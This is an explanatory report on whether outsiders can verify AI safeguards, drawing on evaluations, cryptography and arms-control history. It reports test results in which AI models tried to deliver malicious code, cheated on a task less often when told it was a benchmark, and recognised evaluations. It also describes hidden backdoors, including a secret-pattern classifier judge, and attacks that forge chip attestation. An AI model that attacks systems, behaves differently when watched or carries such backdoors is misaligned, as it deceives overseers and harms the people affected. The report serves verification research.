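| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
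| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
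| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the two zeros at the bottom, but Opus 5.5's is more trustworthy. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged the attack to be wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so GPT-5.5 might behave worse where attacking is easier.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The share was much higher for the newer Claude models.

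GPT-6 Astra's results have the opposite problem. In 89% of runs it stated that its tool outputs were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when it attacked a real person.

A very good test result can hide a serious problem if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, but customers who use it for real work will experience a rate close to 20%.

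AI models now often recognize when they are being tested in some kinds of test. Anthropic examines its models' internal workings during safety audits to see whether this awareness shaped a choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

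Other experiments suggest that test awareness can make behaviour look better. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a quick experiment. The task contained an obvious opportunity to cheat, and Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls these findings very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

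Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so even an honest builder can end up with misleading results. A dishonest builder could also train in harmful behaviour that inspection might miss. An outsider who sees only a good score can't tell either case from a system that behaves well everywhere.

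### Published rules

A company's rules deserve to be taken more seriously when it publishes them. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave that it revised in October 2026, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Anyone with access to the models can compare their behaviour with these documents. Publication also constrains a company to some extent, because a company that breaks its own published rules can't easily claim that it never promised anything.

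Claude's constitution, for example, calls for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". In the experiment with Fable 5.2, adding just one line to a prompt produced evidence that the model fell short of this. Because of the rule, outsiders can reasonably ask Anthropic to explain a result that would otherwise have been a curiosity. They should also note that Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor under both conditions.

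Outsiders can enforce a precise rule more easily than a general value. OpenAI's October revision organised its guidance around five values, including honesty and care, and dropped much of the detailed advice on style. The company reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This may well improve the models' behaviour, and the document keeps some firm boundaries. But it is harder to show that a model lacked care than to show that it did something its developer had expressly forbidden.

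A broken rule doesn't show why the model broke it. Mythos 5's attack on the developer is much better evidence of a failure in training than of Anthropic wanting to attack strangers' software. The company's response may be better evidence of its intentions. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and reported the change in its technical report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A company that cared only about its image would have had some reason not to raise the estimate.

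Publishing an AI system's rules is most useful when outsiders can test the product. A criminal group has no reason to publish its agent's rules, and an army might publish rules for a weapon that outsiders aren't allowed to examine. Even a company whose chatbot follows its published rules perfectly could run another copy of the model under different rules.

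## Can outsiders confirm that a safeguard is running in the deployed system?

A builder who offers a safeguard as evidence makes three claims at once:

1. The system that outsiders inspected has a working safeguard.
2. The system in everyday use is the one they inspected, and it behaves as it did then.
3. The builder has no undeclared system that lacks the safeguard.

Suppose an inspector watches the security firm's defence agent refuse to attack a computer outside a client's network. This is good evidence that the self-evaluation layer works in the copy the inspector tested. The inspector still doesn't know whether clients receive that copy, or whether the firm rents out another copy without the layer.

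*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way for rival states. A state would have to show that its declared models have the required properties and that it produced and used them as declared. It would also have to show that its known data centres do no undeclared work and that it has no hidden ones.

### Volkswagen's test mode

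Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car's driven wheels turning on rollers. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When the readings matched a test, it ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

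The cars that passed the test had the same engines and software as the cars on the road, so comparing them part by part would have revealed no difference. A builder can therefore mislead an inspector either by swapping the system after the inspection or by building one system that behaves differently when tested. Builders may also swap systems without intending to mislead anyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that AI developers often modify a model between the version outside testers see and the version customers get.

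Volkswagen's scheme was exposed after researchers from West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and confessed only when regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

An outsider can do something similar with an AI product by opening an ordinary account and using it as a customer would. This works for a public chatbot if the model doesn't detect the test. It won't work for a weapon or a private agent that outsiders can't use.

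### What inspecting a model can miss

Researchers later found the test-detecting routine in Volkswagen's software. An AI model is harder to search because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read like ordinary code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical search would find a behaviour that was deliberately hidden in a model.

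A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret pattern. In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on every test the bank runs. But the company can secretly tell paying applicants how to slightly change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

One of their proofs covers any model of this kind, as long as the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check:

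1. The model works out its normal answer.
2. A hidden check looks at whether minor details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it.
3. If they do, the model gives the answer the builder wants.

An inspector would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The proof therefore relies only on the existence of secure digital signatures, which much of internet security also relies on. An inspector with access to the model's workings might notice the signature check.

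Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for an inspector who has everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network that start from randomly chosen features. The builder follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. For one kind of network, the problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, the problem is to find a tightly connected group of nodes planted in a random graph.

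They rule out a general guarantee that a careful enough inspector can always find a backdoor. They did not prove that a large language model trained in the usual way can hide one from someone who has its weights, and they give no evidence that any product contains one. The result matters for self-evaluation layers because the judge in such a layer is often a classifier. A dishonest builder could train one that blocks every violation the inspector tries but approves any action containing a secret pattern.

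*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to inspectors who have the full model, but it assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic tool that scrambles a program while preserving what it does. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa consider that approach far from practical, partly because models without backdoors would have to be scrambled too.

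Their own backdoor works in a large class of deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether the backdoor is there. The backdoor lets the builder change any input greatly while barely changing the model's output, so a harmful input could pass for a harmless one. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key could manipulate the model more effectively than the person who planted the backdoor.

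Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data, as is often the case, cannot install a backdoor whose secret rule is too hard for a defender to learn. If a training method can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same method. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the result doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers or edit the weights, both of which a builder under suspicion can do.

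Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that outsiders could check the training itself and supply the random numbers it uses. This suits cases where a company only rents out computing power, but it is much harder when the company also designs the training, as AI developers do.

### How attestation works

Once inspectors are satisfied with a system, they need to know whether the same software is running elsewhere. Attestation answers this with the kind of hash that makes a log tamper-evident:

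1. When a machine starts, code built into a chip calculates a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the model and its safeguards. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The outsider sends the machine a new random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with a private key that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read.
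4. The outsider checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer, then compares the measurements with the values recorded at the inspection.

Suppose the inspector recorded the value 7314 for the defence agent with its self-evaluation layer. If a client's server later returns 7314, the server has loaded the inspected version. If the firm has removed the layer, the server returns a different value, such as 2208.

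Much of this technology already exists. Nvidia and other chip designers sell or have announced chips with Confidential Computing, which combines attestation with protection for the data inside the chip. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. They also describe certificates in which a chip would sign a statement that a particular model produced a particular output. A limited version is available.

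However, the operator has the chip in its own building and can attack it physically. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret attestation keys from fully updated machines and showed that an operator could use such keys to make unprotected AI work appear protected. An operator with the key can sign whatever measurements the outsider hopes to see. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. The equipment's price wouldn't deter the criminal group that expected to steal 50 units from a client, though the group would need the skill to use it.

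The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer, which designs the chip and issues the certificate. A Chinese inspector might not accept the word of an American chipmaker, or vice versa. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and comparing them with the published design, but they call this one of the more ambitious measures.

Even perfect attestation only identifies which software is running. Every Volkswagen would have passed, because every car ran the version the company had submitted. A classifier with a backdoor would pass for the same reason. The intrusion agent might also pass, if the criminal group ran the firm's code unchanged and the measurement didn't cover the list of "authorised systems" that the layer checks.

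### Proving which model gave an answer

A customer who rents a model over the internet may want evidence that doesn't depend on a chip. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues point out that a provider could secretly use a smaller model to save money. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The provider first publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to a specific set of model weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer was computed from those weights and the customer's input.

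Customers can check such proofs in seconds or less, but producing them is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compared several systems, whose speeds depend on the hardware and settings as well as on the method:

| System | Size of model | Speed of proving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) |
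| DeepProve | 124 million to 270 million weights | 86 to 174 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second |

In their own measurements, proving one layer of a 7-billion-weight model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. The company Attestable has a much better figure, and if other providers can match it, proving time may soon stop being the main obstacle.

Faster methods check less of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on the same 7-billion-weight model. The lightweight proof is larger than the full one, at about 3.4 megabytes, and a customer who checks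 one path doesn't check the rest of the calculation.

Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can keep a model's size and design but choose weights that make it work like a much smaller model, and the proof will still pass. The version of zkLLM they measured also had a coding mistake that left the proof untied to the weights, so someone could change the weights without failing the check.

Outsiders can also test the deployed system to check whether the provider has substituted a different model. Suppose the inspected model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and a cheaper one answers 80%. With 400 questions, chance alone would rarely move either score by more than four points, so the swap would be easy to detect. But a provider that recognised the test questions could send them to the better model and all other requests to the cheaper one, much as Volkswagen's cars ran their full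 pollution controls only during emissions tests. The score might also stay the same if the provider kept the model and removed only the self-evaluation layer. To detect that, outsiders would have to send requests that the layer should block.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip that monitors it. The second chip, called a guarantee processor, encrypts and signs data leaving the enclosure, and it can enforce rules about what the AI chip may do. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

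*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains when that last step is necessary. If outsiders only want to verify how a builder has used its chips, tampering only needs to leave a visible trace. If they want a guarantee about future use, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules. The stronger enclosure therefore contains a kill switch, which the designers would keep separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

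The technology is not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. Mechanisms for securely counting a chip's calculations on the chip itself, which a flexHEG could provide, still required basic development. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Nobody has published how much sending all of a chip's data through the guarantee processor would reduce its performance.

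### Looking for undeclared systems

None of these tools helps if outsiders don't know a machine exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden chips would be the first check to fail as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller centres.

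The research group Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and 3.36 million to small companies and unknown owners. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the few factories that make them instead of trying to find secret buildings.

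Even in a known data centre, a small job is easy to hide. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors confirm that declared work used 6.9 million. The 300,000 unaccounted for are too few for a training run that needs 5 million. But an agent without safeguards running on eight chips all month would use only 5,760 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the total.

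This is why Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Their methods might reassure a state about a rival's largest models, but they wouldn't detect the criminal group's agent or a military system that runs on a few servers.

### Six layers of verification

For those large projects, Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance:

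| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run approved software and sign records of their work | Current chips may be easy to hack and expensive to replace |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | The best versions need new equipment close to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Devices measure signs such as power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
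| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | A few loyal people may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If fully developed, each layer could be enough for verification on its own. Because the layers are largely independent, a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat each one separately, so together they provide stronger evidence than several audits of the same log.

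Some researchers are working on simpler versions of the technical layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors wouldn't have to monitor each chip. All such devices raise the worry that inspectors will steal secrets, a problem arms-control negotiators have long faced.

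Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. They think the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion and add rough timings:

| Measure | Technical feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
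| Interviews with staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Classifiers that let verifiers check how people use a model | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Proof from secure hardware that the tested and deployed models match | Medium | 1–4 years |
| The main flexHEG design | Medium | 2–5 years |

These estimates date from November 2024 and assume that governments would respond as urgently as the United States did after the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. Ansari still rated key mechanisms as immature 17 months after the estimates were published, so counting the years from 2024 would be a mistake.

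The two reports differ mainly in emphasis. Baker and colleagues look for enough overlapping methods that the failure of one wouldn't matter. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can make up for missing technology. If nobody trusts the chips to report which model is running, inspectors could sit in the data centre and watch the tests. This would avoid a five-year wait for the technology, but a government would have to tolerate foreign inspectors near its most valuable software.

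### People who know

Whistleblowers can also reveal a system's intended use, which the technical layers can't. A network tap might show that an army was training a model on images of tanks, but an officer who attended the planning meetings could say whose tanks they were and what the army meant to do about them.

Large AI projects involve many possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people knew about a violation and independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be about a 94% chance of at least one report that year. With ten people, the chance would be under 10%. Insiders are therefore fairly unlikely to expose a criminal group of ten, or a government that lets only a few carefully chosen people see the whole plan. Large projects may also need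 fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has told the verifiers, so that they can report any false statements. Regular private meetings would make it harder for a state to tell who had talked. Scher and Thiergart also propose guaranteeing asylum to people who report violations.

A resentful employee could make a false whistleblower report. Such reports are still more credible than a vendor's assurances, because few people would risk losing their job or going to prison for a lie. Protection and financial rewards, which Baker and colleagues also suggest, would bring in more honest reports but weaken the deterrent against false ones. Verifiers would then need documents or a second witness before they acted.

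## What has arms control learned about telling peaceful from military technology?

The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany after the First World War, and the Allies sent inspectors to factories there to judge what the machines were for. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and the Germans argued that they needed the factories to pay reparations. The Allies told their inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery built specially for war, such as lathes for making guns. But many machines could be used for both military and civilian work, and one firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under cover of railway work.

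*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) includes this episode in a study of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from torpedoes to cyber weapons. Nearly all of them also have civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some but not others. The study attributes much of the difference to two properties of the technology.

### Distinguishability and integration

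Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on four attributes:

- Physical properties. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship doesn't need, but some microbes have both lethal and peaceful uses and are too small to see.
- Development path. Civilian and military versions may come from the same equipment and methods, or each may need its own.
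- Deployment pattern. A state may keep its weapons in places, or use them in ways, that would make no sense for civilian equipment.
- Speed of conversion. If turning the civilian version into a weapon takes months, other states have time to notice.

Most of these criteria would do little to distinguish the defence agent from the intrusion agent, because the two share a design and converting one into the other may take only a new list of targets. The deployment pattern is the exception, because the defence agent works on networks whose owners have asked for it.

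Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It matters because inspectors see more than they came to check. An inspector who visits a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones may also learn how its commercial drones work and how many military drones the country could build in a war. A nuclear power plant is separate from most other activity, so an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

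Combining the two properties gives four patterns:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement. Examples are long-range missiles since 1970 and the first satellites | Agreements are possible, but states rely on their own intelligence or limit where inspectors can go. Examples are warships and aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements are possible if states accept close inspection of a narrow range of activities. Examples are nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements. Examples are cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970 |

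The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no permanent system of inspections.

A technology's place in the table can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known centres. American intelligence could now easily tell them apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

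Space rockets and missiles diverged because they had different uses. Missiles went into silos, which protected them from attack, while space rockets grew bigger to lift heavier payloads. To pass off its missiles as space rockets, a state would have had to leave them exposed on launch pads, where they would have been much less useful in a war. The difference was therefore a good signal of a rocket's intended use, because a dishonest state would have given up far more to copy the peaceful design than an honest one gave up by using it.

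### The Space Shuttle and the power station

Satellites moved in the opposite direction. In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle, but a spacecraft that can dock with satellites to repair them can also destroy them. The Soviets even feared that the Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

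The Americans replied that the Shuttle would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect". This may well have been true, but it was a statement about intended use, and American officials struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check it. The Americans had the same worry about Soviet satellites. Inspecting spacecraft might have helped, but by then both countries' armed forces depended on satellites for navigation and intelligence. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information such inspections disclosed could create an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

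Nuclear technology is just as hard to classify from outside. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and an American intelligence report warned in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme looked much like peaceful work. Yet under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. They could still produce enriched uranium and plutonium, provided that inspectors could account for the material.

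Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept this because nuclear technology has few uses. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would send spies as inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they didn't mention any danger to the rest of their armed forces. They also saw a benefit, since Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

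The comparison is persuasive, but the study has weaknesses. The researchers scored the technologies themselves, and the most favourable part of the table contains only two cases, both from the same superpower rivalry. States may also blame verification when they don't want an agreement. A 1985 book from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warned that nobody could be sure how far such concerns were genuine and how far "a convenient device" for preventing agreement. It gave the Reagan administration's position on anti-satellite weapons as an example.

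Vaynman and Volpe can point out that the two governments signed a treaty on missiles and bombers in June 1979, while the satellite talks were making no progress, so hostility alone doesn't explain the failure. They don't claim that technology is the only factor. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make an agreement possible.

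### The forecast for AI

AI seems to belong in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look like civilian AI from outside, with any signs of its purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell what it was for. But AI is becoming part of so many weapons and products that states will fear what else such access might reveal. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", even after its effects are better understood.

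Their appendix rates both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. These ratings are quick judgements, and the main study excludes both technologies because they aren't weapons in themselves.

One proposal is for states to regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they have. For example, a state could promise not to attack hospitals' computers, and others could watch for attacks. This avoids having to infer a system's purpose from its design, but the evidence comes only after the damage is done.

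"Insurmountable" seems too strong for a technology as varied as AI. In controlling nuclear technology, states concentrated on the material a bomb needs and never tried to cover everything that involves nuclear physics. The study itself finds that states have coped with hard-to-distinguish technologies by narrowing agreements in this way. Some AI systems are also easier to classify than others. A targeting program inside a missile has no plausible civilian purpose, whatever its code looks like. The forecast fits general-purpose agents much better, and vendors most often offer built-in safeguards as reassurance about these systems.

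### Aircraft that could not do the job

States have sometimes agreed to make their equipment easier to classify. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), signed in 1979, would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Both countries used the same aircraft models for several jobs, so the negotiators had to decide which aircraft counted as heavy bombers.

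The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (text from the American Presidency Project) counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. These differences had to affect what the aircraft could do, and the other side had to be able to verify them by its own means, such as satellites, though the owner could make them easier to see.

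The Soviet Union used 31 of its Myasishchev aircraft, known in the West as Bisons, as tankers to refuel other planes, and used others as bombers. The treaty gave the Soviets six months from its entry into force to make the tankers visibly unable to serve as bombers. Replacing the bomb bay with a fixed fuel tank might have been enough if the change showed from outside, but painting "tanker" on the side would not have been.

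The treaty accepted a weaker standard where less was at stake. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles needed only "externally observable differences" from one equipped to carry them, and these did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. Both kinds of B-52 counted as heavy bombers under the main limit, so the difference mattered only for a lower limit on cruise-missile carriers and missiles with several warheads.

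Some aircraft didn't fit the rule. The negotiators exempted the Tupolev-142, a Soviet submarine hunter, by name. They also argued for years about whether a new Soviet bomber, which the Americans called Backfire, should count as a heavy bomber. The Federation of American Scientists lists this among the two main disagreements of the 1975 talks. The treaty left the Backfire out, and the Americans had to settle for a promise about its intended use. Moscow stated in writing that it did not intend to give the bomber the range to reach the United States.

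The rule was never fully tested. Neither side ratified SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both honoured its terms until 1986.

A more recent example of a mere marking comes from the New START treaty of 2010, under which the United States converted 41 of its B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024) explains how to tell the two kinds apart in photographs. Bombers that can still carry nuclear weapons have a small triangular fin, about 30 centimetres long, on each side of the rear fuselage, and converted bombers don't.

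The fins are reportedly old antennas that no longer do anything. Unscrewing them would not stop a crew from dropping a nuclear bomb, and Scappatura and Tanter stress that their absence doesn't prove that anyone has converted the aircraft. The Russians can use it to identify the bombers that the United States says it has converted. The evidence for the conversion came from changes elsewhere on the aircraft, which the Americans showed on the first converted bomber and the Russians could inspect. Russia still complained about how the United States had carried out its conversions.

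The marking is still useful. In March 2023 a journalist reported that a nuclear-capable B-52 had flown an exercise with South Korea. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists noticed that the bomber in the official video had no fins and corrected the claim. But the missing fins were good evidence only because a treaty with inspections backed the marking.

### Does the safeguard limit the function or label it?

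The SALT II rule suggests asking what a system could still do with its safeguard in place, and Vaynman and Volpe add the question of how quickly the owner could convert it back.

| Feature | What it prevents | How the owner could reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A log that the builder keeps | Nothing | There is nothing to reverse |
| A kill switch that the operator holds | Nothing, until the operator presses it | By not pressing it |
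| A self-evaluation layer in the builder's software | Forbidden actions, while it is running | By changing a setting, in minutes |
| An agent on a client's computers with no connection beyond the client's network | Attacks by that copy on anyone else | By getting the client to open a connection |
| A survey drone with no weapon mounts and too little lift to carry a weapon | Bombing | By rebuilding the drone, which others might see |

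Like the fins on a B-52, the first two features show an observer how the owner describes the system. That description may be honest, but the features don't limit what the system can do. The self-evaluation layer does, but outsiders can't see it from a distance and the owner can remove it before anyone notices. The survey drone comes closest to what the SALT II negotiators wanted because its distinguishing features make it less useful in war.

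This is hard to achieve in software. An aircraft with no bomb bay stays that way until someone physically modifies it, but a limit on one copy of an AI agent doesn't restrict other copies.

SALT II dealt with a similar problem by applying its limits to whole types. If a state had tested one launcher with an intercontinental missile, every launcher of that type counted, except those used for tests and training. The owner, not its rival, had to prove whether an aircraft or launcher was harmless. Applied to AI, this rule would treat every copy of a capable model as a potential weapon unless its owner could show a relevant difference. A defence ministry could sensibly presume this, but it would be absurd for a regulator to apply the rule to millions of AI office assistants.

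Even a real limit on what a system can do reveals only part of its owner's plans. A Bison tanker with no way to carry bombs could still refuel bombers. An unarmed drone can find targets for an armed one, and an agent that can only search for weaknesses in networks can pass its findings to a person who breaks in.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

When a system's exterior doesn't show whether it is peaceful or military, inspectors have to look inside, and the owner may object even if the system is peaceful. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this conflict mathematically. In the model, one state could secretly arm, and another wants to monitor it. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it, but it must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit what it has learned than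 keep the agreement.

The first requirement looks like this if one ignores the lower value of future gains:

*R* × [*s* + *p*(1 − *s*)] ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*

*R* is the reward for complying, *s* is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in one round, and *p* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *G* is the value of the weapon after the agreement collapses, and *k* is the cost of trying. The state loses its reward if monitors catch it. It also loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because a finished weapon soon becomes known.

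Suppose the reward is worth 30 units, the weapon is worth 100, and the programme costs 2 to attempt and has a 20% chance of success. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18. For the expected loss of the reward to be at least as large, monitors need at least a 0.6 chance of detecting the cheating, since 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Now suppose the agreement is worth 24 to the monitoring state, while using the inspectors' findings to attack would be worth 40 × *p*. The state will keep the agreement as long as *p* is no higher than 0.6, so any level of monitoring between 0.5 and 0.6 suits both sides. But if the inspected factory shares a site with an air-defence headquarters, the same visits would reveal more, and attacking might be worth 60 × *p*. The safe limit would then fall to 0.4, below the 0.5 that the monitoring state needs, so no agreement would be possible.

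The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is surprising because people usually blame the failure of arms control on the temptation to cheat. It also explains why a narrower inspection can be more useful than a more thorough one.

Coe and Vaynman find the conflict in three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, and Britain resisted them because they would have exposed weaknesses in its own forces. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

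The third setting is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and American officials took its secrecy to mean that it still had weapons programmes. But Iraq had suspended them by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, it blocked inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow the regime. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

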